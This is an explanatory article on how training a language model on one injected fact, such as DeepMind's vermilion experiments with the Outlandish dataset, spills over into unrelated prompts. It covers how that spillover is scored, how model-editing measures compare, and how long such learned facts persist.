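# Priming and spillover when a language model learns a single new fact

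## What is spillover from a newly learned fact?

A large language model is a computer program that predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, and often train it again later to add recent facts or fit it to a particular job. Training on a new text changes the model's predictions for that text, as intended, but it also changes predictions elsewhere, sometimes in unrelated contexts. Spillover is any change in the model's predictions outside the new text, whether wanted or not.

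Sun, Aksitov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) give a clear example of spillover in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*. They trained a model on a short invented text about hurricanes, which ends with the claim that "the feeling of joy is most often associated with the color vermilion", a bright orange-red. When then given the words "The color of polluted water is", the model continued, "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". It also gave vermilion as the colour of human skin and of sand. The model kept a sensible answer for polluted water, but for sand "vermilion" replaced "gray", which it had previously given a high probability.

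Sun and colleagues published this work at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference. A 2024 workshop paper, *How new data pollutes LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, had already reported the effect.

### How one text changes a model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word is usually a single token, while a rare one may take several. At each position in a text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write a longer passage, the software picks one token, appends it and runs the computation again. After "The color of sand typically is", a good model assigns much of the probability to words like "gray" or "tan" and almost none to "vermilion". Researchers can still measure whether that small probability rises or falls, even when the word never appears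 in an answer.

They often convert this number into surprise, or "surprisal" in the technical literature. *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2019) gives the usual definition, the negative logarithm of the word's probability given the words before it:

$$\text{surprise}(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{preceding words})$$

A word with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has a surprise of about 10 bits. "Surprise" here refers only to this measurement, not to a feeling in the model.

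Training aims to reduce the same quantity. The model predicts each next token of a real text, and the loss, or penalty for predicting badly, is the average surprise of the tokens that actually came. A word's surprise is therefore its contribution to the loss, as *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* points out. (Training software normally uses the natural logarithm instead of base 2, which only changes the unit.) In a sentence that is otherwise easy to predict, one improbable word can account for most of the loss.

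To reduce the loss, the software adjusts the model's weights, the very many numbers that determine its predictions. It computes the gradient, which indicates for every weight how the loss would change if that weight moved a little, and then shifts each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form this gradient update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla_\theta L$$

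where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Sun and colleagues used Adam, a common variant that rescales the step for each weight separately. Nothing in either procedure confines the step to weights that matter only for sentences about joy. Many of the same weights take part in computing what comes after "The color of sand", so an update that makes "vermilion" more probable in one place can make it more probable in the other.

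Training software usually averages the loss over a small group of texts, called a minibatch, and makes one update per group. In the DeepMind experiments, each minibatch held eight texts. For 20 to 40 minibatches in a row, the team replaced one of the eight with the injected text, a text that researchers insert into training to trace its effects. The other seven came from the training already under way, which was continued pretraining in some runs (further next-word training on ordinary text, here Wikipedia) and fine-tuning in others (training on a narrower task, here using Alpaca, a collection of instructions with suitable responses).

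### Recall, correct use and misplaced use

The clearest sign that training on the hurricane text has worked is recall. Given the text up to the words "associated with the color", the model now continues with "vermilion". But a model could reproduce the sentence without ever using it for anything else.

Using a fact correctly also means applying it to questions the training text didn't cover. A model that had learned the claim about joy could reasonably suggest vermilion when a user asks which paint suits a joyful scene, even if the training text never mentioned paint. Researchers call this generalization, and it is usually why people add facts to a model.

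The claim about joy gives no reason to call sand vermilion, so a model that does so is using the word where the fact doesn't apply. Sun's team studied this misplaced use of the injected text's key word, which they call priming.

The answers about paint and sand are both spillover because, in both, "vermilion" has become more likely in a context that the training text did not contain. They differ in whether the fact is relevant to the context. People can't determine this from the probability alone, so they have to judge it when they choose the test prompts. The judgement is easy for sand and polluted water. Human skin is a less suitable choice because a joyful face may well flush.

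Framing also complicates the judgement. In another of the injected texts, a friend has published a book of nonsensical claims, including that a ripe banana is vermilion. Strictly, the text supports only a conclusion about the book, so a model that went on to describe bananas as vermilion would already be going beyond what the text supports.

The two DeepMind papers differ on whether priming is always undesirable. The abstract of *How new data pollutes LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* defines priming as an undesirable effect that pollutes existing knowledge, and contrasts it with generalization. In the later paper, Sun and colleagues allow that priming can also enable useful generalization, and object to it only where knowledge spreads into unrelated contexts. The later usage fits their measurements better, since whether a rise in a word's probability is right or wrong depends on the prompt.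 From here on, priming means such a rise in contexts other than the injected text. The standard test prompts are unrelated to the injected fact, so a rise on those prompts counts as an error.

Of the three outcomes, correct use has received the least attention in this work. Sun and colleagues measured recall and priming directly, and compared priming with two measures from model editing, a field that tries to change single facts inside a trained model. For the first, "locality", they trained a model on a reworded version of a text and checked whether the keyword became more probable in the original. For the second, "portability", they did the same but moved the reworded version's last sentence, which contained the keyword, to the front. Priming correlated with both measures. However, both test whether a fact survives rewording or reordering, which is closer to recall than to inference. They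 don't test whether a model can infer that joyful scenes call for orange-red paint. If a method for reducing priming suppressed wanted inferences along with unwanted ones, these measures could miss it.

### Where the word "priming" comes from

The term "priming" comes from experimental psychology, where it means the effect of one stimulus on the response to a later one. Sun's team cite works including a classic reaction-time study, *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words* (Meyer and Schvaneveldt, 1971). In that study, twelve high-school students saw two strings of letters, one above the other, and pressed a "yes" key if both were English words. They took an average of 855 milliseconds for associated pairs such as bread and butter, and 940 milliseconds for unassociated pairs such as bread and doctor. A second group, who judged whether the two strings were of the same kind (both words or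 both non-words), responded 117 milliseconds faster to associated pairs than to unassociated ones.

Meyer and Schvaneveldt proposed that people check the upper string first and the lower one second, and that retrieving one word from memory makes a related word faster to retrieve. The students they tested saw both words at once, so "earlier" and "later" refer to the proposed order of mental steps, not the order of the display. The 1971 paper does not use the word "priming". Psychologists later named the effect semantic priming, and in semantic priming experiments today, the related word normally appears before the word people respond to.

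A language model has no comparable reaction time, so researchers look for a change in probability or surprise instead. It is harder to decide what should count as the earlier stimulus. In the doctoral thesis *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, Li (2022) says the method does not carry over naturally because language models have no concept of time, and describes two workarounds.

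One method is to put the stimulus in the prompt. In *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020) tested BERT, a Google model that fills in blanks. They placed either "airplane" or "table" before sentences such as "I want to become a ___" and compared the probability BERT gave "pilot" in the two cases. Related words made their targets more probable, mainly when many words could fill the blank. When the sentence already pointed strongly to one answer, a related word often made the target less probable. Li objects that a lone word in front of a sentence does not occur in natural text, so the model's reaction to it may not be typical.

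This sense is still in use. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) gave models a complete sentence, such as one about giving a toy to a man, followed by an unfinished one. The models tended to complete the second sentence with the grammatical structure of the first. In all such experiments, the model's weights don't change, and the effect disappears once the prompt is removed.

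The other workaround is to train the model a little further. In *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019) took fully trained models of an older type, trained each on 20 more sentences that shared a grammatical structure, and then measured the surprise of 50 new sentences. Surprise fell further for sentences with the same structure than for sentences with the same content words in a different structure. Their justification was that priming in people can build up and last, so that a structure gets easier to process the more often a reader has met it. Pucci and colleagues mention in their review that psychologists have a similar pair of explanations for priming in people. Either a recent word stays active in memory for a while, or the speaker has learned something from it, and further training is closer to the second.

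The vermilion experiments take this second approach, and "priming" below always has the training sense. When the researchers ask about sand, the hurricane text is no longer in front of the model, so it can only affect the answer through the weights. Prasad and colleagues used the spread from one sentence to another to find out which structures a model represents in similar ways, whereas Sun's team treats the spread itself as the problem.

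The two senses are not interchangeable in practice. Sun and colleagues also put their texts into the prompt to test in-context learning, where a model uses information in the prompt with no change to its weights. The keyword's improbability was then much less strongly related to the amount of priming than it was after training, although the relation remained visible for a few keywords, including "electrician". The comparison is loose because their prompt included statements that the strange story was true and that many strange consequences could be drawn from it, and the training runs had no equivalent.

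### Why researchers inject one fact at a time

In ordinary training, it would be very hard to trace spillover to its source. A fine-tuning set may contain thousands of texts, and if the model describes sand as vermilion afterwards, any one of them could be responsible, or several together. To isolate the effect of a single fact, Sun and colleagues ran a separate experiment for each injected text in most of their work, with 1,320 experiments for each full set of training conditions. If "vermilion" becomes more probable after a run in which the only unusual text was about joy and vermilion, that text is very probably the cause.

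The injected text may not explain all of the change in a keyword's probability, because the other seven texts in every minibatch were ordinary ones that also changed the weights. The researchers compare the model before and after training, so their comparison includes the effect of those texts. This can hardly matter for a word as rare as "vermilion", but the keywords also include "teacher" and "Canada", which are common in Wikipedia articles. The ordinary texts might shift the probabilities of those words slightly on their own. The researchers could measure that shift and subtract it by repeating the training on the same minibatches, with an ordinary text in place of the injected one.

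## How is spillover from a single fact measured?

If a text about vermilion spills over more than a text about Canada, the cause could lie in the content of the two texts or simply in the words "vermilion" and "Canada". To separate these explanations, researchers need many texts that lead to the same word in different ways. Sun and colleagues built a dataset of 1,320 short texts for this purpose and called it Outlandish. (Their 2024 workshop paper used the same name for a smaller set of five facts.)

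### The Outlandish texts

Each text contains one of 12 keywords, whose probabilities the researchers track. The keywords belong to four themes: colours (mauve, vermilion, purple), places (Guatemala, Tajikistan, Canada), jobs (nutritionist, electrician, teacher) and foods (ramen, haggis, spaghetti). Every keyword has 110 texts, ten in each of 11 categories.

The team produced the texts with Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google language model. For most categories they gave it three nouns, such as "hurricane", "lullaby" and "vermilion", and asked for a passage of a particular kind. The keyword had to appear in the last sentence and nowhere else, and it could not be plural or possessive.

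The categories run roughly from plain truth to nonsense. The first seven are, in order, longer true facts, terser true facts, boring stories, rambling stories, mock encyclopedia entries about a new discovery, stories crowded with characters, and strange claims the narrator got from a friend. The last four are fantastical stories, claims about an invented land, articles full of deliberate falsehoods, and fantastical stories with their words in random order. The team created the claims from a friend and the claims about an invented land by joining a fixed phrase to a "weird fact" about the keyword, and they shuffled the words in the last category themselves.

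One of the terse true texts ends with the sentence "Most states require a bachelor degree to become a teacher." In one of the false articles, a compass measures the temperature of a geyser, with its needle "ultimately settling in the direction of the nearest haggis". A shuffled story ends with "failed lullaby the hurricane vermilion".

The team told Gemini to use the keyword in a reasonable, truthful way in the true, boring and rambling texts, but asked for a "really unnatural" use in the crowded, fantastical and false ones. A false text therefore tends to differ from a true one in genre and in how well the keyword fits its sentence, so a gap between the two categories can't show the effect of falsehood alone. The design suits comparisons between texts that share a keyword but vary widely in how well it fits the preceding words. The team's main finding, that a keyword's probability before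 training predicts how far it spreads, rests on this kind of comparison.

### The training protocol

Sun and colleagues put every text through the same procedure, each in its own run:

1. They record the keyword's probability in two kinds of context. One is the text's own context prefix, meaning everything that comes before the keyword. The other is a set of thematic prefixes, which are test prompts on the keyword's general theme but unconnected with the injected fact, such as "The color of the sand typically is".
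2. They train the model with the text in one of the eight places in each minibatch, for 20 minibatches during Alpaca fine-tuning and 40 during Wikipedia pretraining, at a constant learning rate of 0.00005.
3. They record the same probabilities again.

In an Alpaca run, 20 of the 160 items the model trains on are copies of one text. That text appears in every update, which few texts do in ordinary training. The Wikipedia runs use 40 copies, but the team also tried 20 on one model and saw the same overall pattern.

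The models were two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 (XS and S), FLAN (a version of PaLM 2 that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions), Google's Gemma-2b and Meta's Llama-7b. The last two are small by current standards, with about two billion and seven billion weights. Ten combinations of model and training condition were tested on the full dataset, which took 13,200 runs in all. To save computing time, several other experiments used only the 440 texts for "vermilion", "electrician", "Tajikistan" and "haggis". That subset has one keyword from each theme but leaves out the most familiar keywords, such as "purple" and "Canada".

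### The two scores

The memorization score shows how much training raised the keyword's probability in the injected text itself:

$$S_{\text{mem}} = \frac{P_{\text{after}}(k \mid C)}{P_{\text{before}}(k \mid C)}$$

Here $k$ is the keyword and $C$ the context prefix. The priming score uses the same ratio for each thematic prefix $T_1, \dots, T_n$ and takes the mean:

$$S_{\text{prime}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{P_{\text{after}}(k \mid T_j)}{P_{\text{before}}(k \mid T_j)}$$

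A priming score of 10 means that the keyword became ten times as probable on average. But an average of ratios can behave oddly, as an invented example with two prompts shows:

| | Probability before | Probability after | Ratio | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.000999 |
| Prompt B | 0.001 | 0.002 | 2 | 0.001 |

The priming score is (1,000 + 2) / 2 = 501. The geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, is about 45. Averaging the probabilities first and then dividing gives about 3. All three are legitimate summaries of the same data. The keyword's probability of coming next rose by about 0.001 on both prompts, yet prompt A contributes 500 times as much to the priming score as prompt B.

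A high score can therefore come from a single prompt where the keyword was initially almost impossible. The score of 501 does not mean that the word now appears 501 times as often across all the prompts. Sun's team analyse the logarithm of the score, which compresses large values, but they take it after averaging, so prompt A still largely determines the result. In base 10, the logarithm of 501 is 2.7, while the average of the two prompts' separate logarithms is 1.65.

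The averaging also pushes the score upwards even when there is no systematic change. If the keyword's probability doubles on one prompt and halves on another, the score is (2 + 0.5) / 2 = 1.25. A score slightly above 1 is therefore weak evidence of priming, especially without a control run on only ordinary texts.

Because no probability can exceed 1, the starting probability also limits how high the score can go. A keyword that starts at 0.01 can become at most 100 times as probable, while one that starts at 0.000001 can become up to a million times as probable. Comparing the scores of a rare word and a common one is therefore risky, as is comparing two models that start from different probabilities. Comparisons within one keyword are safer. All 110 texts for "vermilion" share the same test prompts and, for a given model, the same starting probabilities, so a higher score reflects a larger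 rise after training. The team plotted the 12 keywords both separately and pooled, and the separate plots are more reliable.

The memorization score lacks this protection because each text has its own context prefix and therefore its own starting probability. Suppose training raises the keyword's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 in one text and from 0.00001 to 0.01 in another. The first text scores 9 and the second scores 1,000, even though the model now completes the first correctly nearly always and the second almost never. We need the final probability as well as the ratio to tell whether a model has learned a text.

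A thousandfold rise in probability can still leave a word very unlikely, so the team also checked the text the model writes. They had PaLM 2 generate ten more tokens after the test prompts, picking each token at random in proportion to its probability (a "temperature" of 1), and counted how often the keyword appeared. The keyword appeared more often when its measured probability was higher, so the effect does reach the model's output. However, the check used the four-keyword subset, and the evidence is weaker for words like "Canada".

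Sampling also covers more of the answer than the score, which is computed only at the position directly after the prompt. In the answer about polluted water, which begins with "muddy brown", the keyword is the tenth word. If each word and the comma count as one token, the keyword falls just outside the ten-token window. An answer like this could add little to the score even though a reader would notice the keyword at once.

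### How model editing measures side effects

Model-editing researchers had to measure side effects several years before Outlandish. They usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Lionel Messi, team, Inter Miami). This makes it easier to decide in advance what an edit should change.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, divide all prompts into two groups. Prompts in the edit's scope, $I$, should get the new answer $y_e$, and prompts outside it, $O$, should get whatever the original model $f_\theta$ gave:

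$$f_{\theta_e}(x) = \begin{cases} y_e & \text{if } x \in I \\ f_\theta(x) & \text{if } x \in O \end{cases}$$

Locality is the share of prompts outside the edit's scope on which the model's prediction stays the same. Portability is accuracy on questions that depend on the edited fact without repeating it. If an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, the model's answer to where he lived as a student should also change from Dublin to Ann Arbor. Yao and colleagues include two simpler tests under portability, replacing the subject with an alias and asking the question in reverse.

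Locality and the priming score can give different results for the same prompt. If the probability of "vermilion" after the sand prompt rises from 0.000001 to 0.001 but "gray" remains the most probable answer, locality does not change, while the priming ratio for that prompt is 1,000. If "tan" replaces "gray" as the most probable answer, the prompt counts as a locality failure, but the priming score may not change. Definitions of locality also vary. *EAMET* (2025), an editing study, defines it as the share of correct answers on neighbouring prompts, so a wrong answer that the edit leaves unchanged counts against the method there but not under Yao and colleagues' definition.

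The choice of test prompts matters as much as the formula. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records. Each record contains a false statement and ten "neighbourhood prompts" about similar subjects for which the old answer is still right. The neighbourhood score is the share of these prompts on which the model gives the right answer a higher probability than the injected one. The paper also reports the average difference between the two probabilities, which, unlike a ratio, doesn't exaggerate changes from tiny starting values.

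When Meng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, on one false statement at a time, the neighbourhood score fell from 78.1 to 40.4 percent. On an older benchmark whose unrelated questions cover a very wide range of facts, accuracy fell only from 24.2 to 23.2 percent. They concluded that random facts are an insensitive test, because leakage is most likely to reach related subjects. In one example, they changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. With two of the editing methods, the model then also described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as a medical scientist. This closely resembles the vermilion case, although Millikan is more closely related to Curie than sand is to joy. Thematic prefixes are less closely related to the learned fact than CounterFact's neighbours but more closely than random questions, and a result on one kind of prompt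 doesn't carry over to the others.

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) makes the neighbourhood test stricter by adding the edited statement to the front of each prompt. Yao and colleagues ran a test of this kind on GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. ROME, a method that rewrites a small part of the weights to change one fact, had a locality of 94 percent on ordinary CounterFact prompts and 50 percent on the stricter test. But this test mixes the effect of having the new fact in the prompt with the effect of having it in the weights, which the vermilion experiments keep separate.

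### Ripple effects

Some changes outside the edited sentence are needed to keep the model consistent. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these ripple effects. If an edit changes Messi's team, his league and country of residence may have to change too, and a model that doesn't update them holds contradictory facts.

The RippleEdits benchmark has six kinds of test. Four cover facts that should change. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe, the model must also list Prince as Carminowe's sibling and include Carminowe's profession when asked about the professions of Prince's siblings. It should still name Carminowe as a sibling when a question refers to Prince by his full name or as the founder of Paisley Park Records. The other two kinds cover facts that should stay the same, such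 as who Prince's mother is and that his existing sister is still his sister.

Editing methods averaged between 38 and 66 percent on these tests. These averages include only successful edits and questions the model could answer before the edit. The researchers then examined samples of the failures, including some from models that had received the new fact in the prompt. In at least 68 percent of them, the model gave a wrong or unrelated answer, or a non-answer such as "unknown", rather than repeating its old answer. So a model can fail to draw the right inferences from a new fact (too little wanted spillover) and still change its other answers (too much unwanted spillover).

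*Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses "ripple effect" to mean unwanted side effects, which is nearly the opposite of what Cohen and colleagues mean by it.

RippleEdits covers only facts within two steps of the edited one. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, it can't test whether editing the capital of France changes the model's answer about the population of Poland. They explain that such a test is hard to build because there are very many distant facts and no automatic way to decide which ones an edit should affect. Sun's team avoid the problem by writing prompts plainly unrelated to the injected claim and tracking a single word.

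### Comparing priming with the editing measures

The names "locality" and "portability" are misleading in the correlations that Sun and colleagues report. They had to adapt both measures because their texts are free-flowing stories without a clear subject, relation and object. They use "locality" for success on a reworded text, which counts as generalization in Yao and colleagues' scheme. In that scheme, locality means that the model's responses to unrelated prompts have not changed. Sun and colleagues use "portability" for a reordering test, which corresponds loosely to the reversed question and not to the inference about Ann Arbor.

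The correlation therefore suggests that the texts that spread most into unrelated prompts also carry over best to rewordings of themselves. It doesn't show that the priming score agrees with established measures of side effects. A method that reduces priming might also weaken the useful transfer to rewordings, so a study of such a method should report both.

The team also trained PaLM 2 on statements from CounterFact to test whether an existing dataset would have worked as well. They used the first 100 statements that matched their own topics, mainly places and jobs, with the same training and the same kind of test prompts. The CounterFact statements covered a narrower range of priming scores and of what the team call natural language richness. This supports the choice of longer and more varied texts, since a relationship between two quantities is hard to detect when neither varies much.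 Sample size may explain some of the difference, though, because 100 statements will usually span a narrower range than several hundred.

### What the priming score leaves out

Training on the joy text could make "scarlet" or "orange" more probable for sand without changing the priming score, which tracks only the exact keyword. Sun and colleagues suggest extending the measure to synonyms and broader category words in future work. Rare keywords are also difficult to score because the formulas treat the keyword as one token, but a model may split a word like "haggis" into several pieces. A score based on the first piece alone would also count other words that start with that piece.

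The priming score also doesn't measure damage that doesn't involve the keyword. The model might forget that sand is usually gray, or get worse at arithmetic, and the score could still be close to 1. The team compared next-word prediction on Wikipedia with and without one of their remedies. This comparison would reveal broad damage from that remedy, but probably not the loss of a few facts.

A fuller measure would compare the model's whole set of next-word probabilities before and after training. One standard quantity for this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a test prompt $T$ is

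$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{w} P_{\text{after}}(w \mid T) \, \log \frac{P_{\text{after}}(w \mid T)}{P_{\text{before}}(w \mid T)}$$

The sum runs over every token $w$ in the vocabulary, so a rise in "scarlet" would count as well as a rise in "vermilion". It also weights each ratio by the token's probability after training, which limits the influence of words that remain very unlikely. Meng and colleagues already use this quantity in ROME to keep the model's general description of a subject close to the original while they change one fact about that subject. The quantity would not replace the priming score, because it treats harmless changes, such as "tan" overtaking "gray" for sand, the same as harmful ones.

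## How far does one fact spread, and how long does it last?

Prompts about the colour of sand or polluted water can be completed with the same kind of word that the hurricane text supplies, even though sand and polluted water have little to do with joy. The standard test prompts therefore show how far priming spreads within a single theme. To see whether it spreads further, Sun's team also tested keywords on prompts from other themes, such as "vermilion" on prompts about countries or jobs.

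### From one theme to another

Sun and colleagues call a thematic prefix "matched" if it shares the keyword's theme and "unmatched" if it doesn't. To compare the two, they trained PaLM 2 on the four-keyword subset and counted how often the keyword appeared in ten sampled tokens. It still appeared after unmatched prompts, but much less often than after matched ones.

The cause of the drop is unclear, because changing the theme also changes the kind of word that fits. A colour naturally completes "The color of sand typically is", but usually doesn't fit after a prompt about a country. The wording also changes, since the hurricane text ends with "the color vermilion" and the matched prompts also contain "the color". Shared wording may matter more than shared meaning, as *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found for errors in models trained on many new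 facts. A prompt such as "She painted the front door" would help separate these explanations, because a colour fits next even though the prompt doesn't contain the word "color".

The measure also affects how large the drop looks, because a count of appearances depends on a word's final probability, not on the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before. If training made "vermilion" 1,000 times as probable after every prompt, its probability might reach 0.01 after a colour prompt but only 0.00001 after a country prompt. So the lower count on unmatched prompts doesn't prove that the priming score is smaller there, but it does mean a user is much less likely to see the error.

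Other prompts are more closely related to the injected fact than sand is to joy. In *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024), an earlier study by the same team, Sun, Miller and colleagues trained a model on the claim that mammals came to Earth from Uranus 79 million years ago. The model then used "79" for the running speed of mammals, the distance they travelled and their DNA content. Like the injected text, these prompts are about mammals and call for a number, which makes them much like the Curie and Millikan case in model editing.

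With only matched and unmatched prompts, we can't tell whether priming fades gradually or stops abruptly at the edge of a theme. *RippleBench* (2025) offers a finer approach, in which the side effect of a change to a concept $c$ is a curve instead of a single number:

$$R_c(x) = \text{average of } \Delta(c') \text{ over all concepts } c' \text{ with } d(c, c') = x$$

$\Delta(c')$ is the change in the model's performance on another concept $c'$, and $d$ is the distance between the two concepts. The distance could be the number of links between them in a database of facts, or the position of one in a list of search results for the other. To apply this to priming, researchers would replace $\Delta$ with the change in the keyword's probability, measured on prompts at many distances. They would still have to keep the kind of answer constant, or the curve would have the same problem as the two-way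 comparison.

### Displaced answers

Sun and colleagues report that the keyword often replaced answers to which the model had given a high probability, which makes priming matter more than if it affected only questions on which the model was already unsure. For a test prompt, they compare the probability of the top answer before training with the probability of the keyword before and after training.

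The comparison leaves out a fourth number, the probability of the old answer after training. We know that the other answers must lose ground as a group, because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1. In the simplest case, training raises the keyword $k$ and scales down every other token $w$ by the same factor:

$$P_{\text{after}}(w) = P_{\text{before}}(w) \times \frac{1 - P_{\text{after}}(k)}{1 - P_{\text{before}}(k)}$$

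As an invented example, suppose that a model gives "gray" a probability of 0.6 and "tan" 0.2 as the colour of sand. Training then raises "vermilion" from almost nothing to 0.7, while "gray" falls to 0.18 and "tan" to 0.06. "Gray" is still three times as probable as "tan", so the model's relative predictions for the ordinary colours of sand are unchanged. If "gray" had fallen below "tan", the training would have changed those predictions too. The three published numbers are compatible with either outcome.

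An old answer may be able to come back after a model learns a new one. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) describes a controlled experiment in which fine-tuning on new facts made a model's recall of old facts collapse. As training continued on the same new facts, recall of the old ones recovered, then slowly declined again. The model did not see the old facts during this training, so the recovery must have come from knowledge still stored in the weights. With a different choice of new answers, the same procedure produced steady forgetting and no recovery. "Gray" could therefore survive in the weights while "vermilion" is the top answer, but the DeepMind experiments don't test this.

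### Two facts learned together

Sun and colleagues began testing how facts interact by pairing each text in the four-keyword subset with a text from a different theme. During Alpaca fine-tuning, every minibatch of eight examples included both texts. The amount of priming was not statistically different from that after training on one text, and less probable keywords still went with more priming for both texts in a pair. The team concluded that the two facts did not interfere with each other, "at least in this initial experiment".

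Using texts with different themes makes interference less likely, because priming is weak across themes. A text about Tajikistan, for example, has little effect on prompts about colours. Two texts about colours could compete directly. If one made "vermilion" more probable as the colour of sand and the other did the same for "mauve", the two words could not both reach a probability of 0.7. The texts might also reinforce each other by making unusual colours in general more probable. A test with two colours would show which effect is stronger.

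An interaction too small to notice between two facts could also matter among many. Suppose each additional fact increased the priming from every other fact by 1 percent. This would be very hard to detect with two facts, but with 100 it would compound to a factor of about 2.7. The number of possible interactions also grows faster than the number of facts, since two facts form one pair and 1,000 facts form 499,500.

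If each of 1,000 facts primed its own keyword exactly as it does alone, with no interaction between facts, the model would tend to misplace up to 1,000 words. Training on that many facts also changes the experimental conditions, because eight injected texts would fill a minibatch of this size and leave no room for ordinary texts.

### How long the model can recall the fact

Sun's team looked at duration in the 2024 study, which used the smaller version of Outlandish. Its five facts are two-sentence paragraphs that contradict common knowledge, each with four or five unusual keywords. One claims that clouds are sheep grazing in the sky, whose dreams appear as gnomes. To test whether a fact would last without being repeated word for word, the researchers had Google's chatbot Gemini Advanced write 20 versions of each sentence. They then combined first and second sentences into at least 200 wordings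 per fact. In a set of 200, each version of a sentence appears about ten times, so the set is less varied than its size suggests.

The main model was PaLM-8B, which has eight billion weights and belongs to the generation before PaLM 2. During fine-tuning on Alpaca, the team replaced one of the two texts in a minibatch with a wording of the fact. After the last presentation, they continued the ordinary fine-tuning and kept testing the keywords in two ways. The first test was whether the correct keyword was the model's most probable next token. The second was perplexity, which is the exponential of the average surprise (measured with the natural logarithm):

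$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left[-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(k_i \mid \text{all preceding words})\right]$$

A perplexity of 100 means that the model predicted the $n$ keywords about as well as if it had guessed among 100 equally likely tokens each time.

Before training, the model predicted none of the keywords correctly. Sun and colleagues found that after 200 presentations, the memory lasted for 10,000 further steps. They also compared 10, 50 and 200 presentations at the start of fine-tuning. In all three cases the model forgot quickly at first, but then the loss levelled off, and the model still recalled some of the main keywords after 10,000 steps. It also remembered the contradictory facts for longer than ordinary or scrambled paragraphs with the same keywords.

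The fine-tuning runs lasted only 10,000 to 15,000 steps, so 10,000 is a safer figure than the abstract's "tens of thousands". This is less training than it may seem, because each minibatch held only two texts. The 2025 experiments would cover the same 20,000 texts in 2,500 steps. The team also found long-lasting recall in models with between 128 million and 24 billion weights, with two other fine-tuning datasets, and with minibatches of up to 32 texts on a smaller model.

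The model likely remembered the fact for so long partly because later fine-tuning did little to reverse the weight changes made by learning it. The researchers compared the directions of weight changes using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The changes from learning the fact and from fine-tuning on Alpaca had a similarity of about 0.003, while the changes from two successive blocks of ten presentations of the same fact had a similarity of 0.88. The value near 0 is unsurprising, because two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. It suggests that the fact and the Alpaca texts did not conflict, though training on closely related material might conflict more.

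Later studies found less durable memories under other conditions. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) followed single copies of documents during the training of OLMo 2, an open language model, by comparing it with a control model that had not seen the copies but received the same data afterwards. The trace of a copy fell to 68 percent of its measured peak after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39 percent after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19 percent after 12,000 to 16,000. These percentages are upper limits, because the first measurement came some time after the model saw the copy, when the trace had already faded from its true peak. A single copy in a large training run is a much weaker exposure than 200 presentations in a short one, which may explain much of the difference.

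How long a fact lasts also depends on how the model learns later ones. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a model on one fact and then on ten others. The model could still answer questions about the first fact 8 to 9 percent of the time when it learned the later facts from repeated fixed statements, and 44 to 48 percent of the time when it learned them from varied examples. How the first fact was taught made little difference.

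### How long priming lasts

All these experiments measure memory of the learned text or fact. The test in the five-fact study is especially close to the training text, because the model sees all the preceding words of the paragraph, including any earlier keywords, when it predicts each keyword. A model could keep passing this test for 10,000 steps but stop misusing the keywords in other contexts much sooner.

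How long priming lasts is unknown, because neither DeepMind study followed priming itself over later training. The 2025 experiments measured it after the last presentation of the injected text, without a long period of ordinary training in between. The closest test was a set of runs with up to 49 ordinary minibatches between presentations, in which the usual pattern of priming still appeared. The 2024 study reports priming "following finetuning" but gives no measurements over time.

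There is reason to expect priming to fade faster than recall. Ordinary text often mentions the colours of familiar things, and whenever a model gives "vermilion" too much probability in such a sentence, training lowers that probability. Very little ordinary text leads up to a claim about hurricanes and the colour of joy, so training would do less to weaken the model's memory of the original sentence.

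A small amount of priming could persist after the visible errors disappear. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* reports that a fact's statement can remain more probable than it was before training even when the model can no longer answer any test question about it. If priming behaves the same way, "vermilion" could disappear from the model's answers about sand while its priming score stayed well above 1. A study of duration would need to track both the visible errors and the priming score.

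## How well does the surprise of the new word predict the spillover?

Researchers have to train the model on a fact to find out how far it spreads or how long it lasts. A measurement that predicted the spillover would let developers find risky texts before training. The best candidate Sun and colleagues found is keyword probability, the probability the model gives the keyword after the context prefix, measured before any training on the text. The lower this probability was, the more the keyword tended to spread.

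### Eight measurements taken before training

The team took eight measurements of each of the 1,320 texts. Some describe the text alone, such as its length and how easy it is to read. Others depend on the model, including the loss on the whole text, the keyword's probability and the entropy at the keyword. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its prediction over the possible next tokens:

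$$H = -\sum_{w} P_{\text{before}}(w \mid C) \, \log P_{\text{before}}(w \mid C)$$

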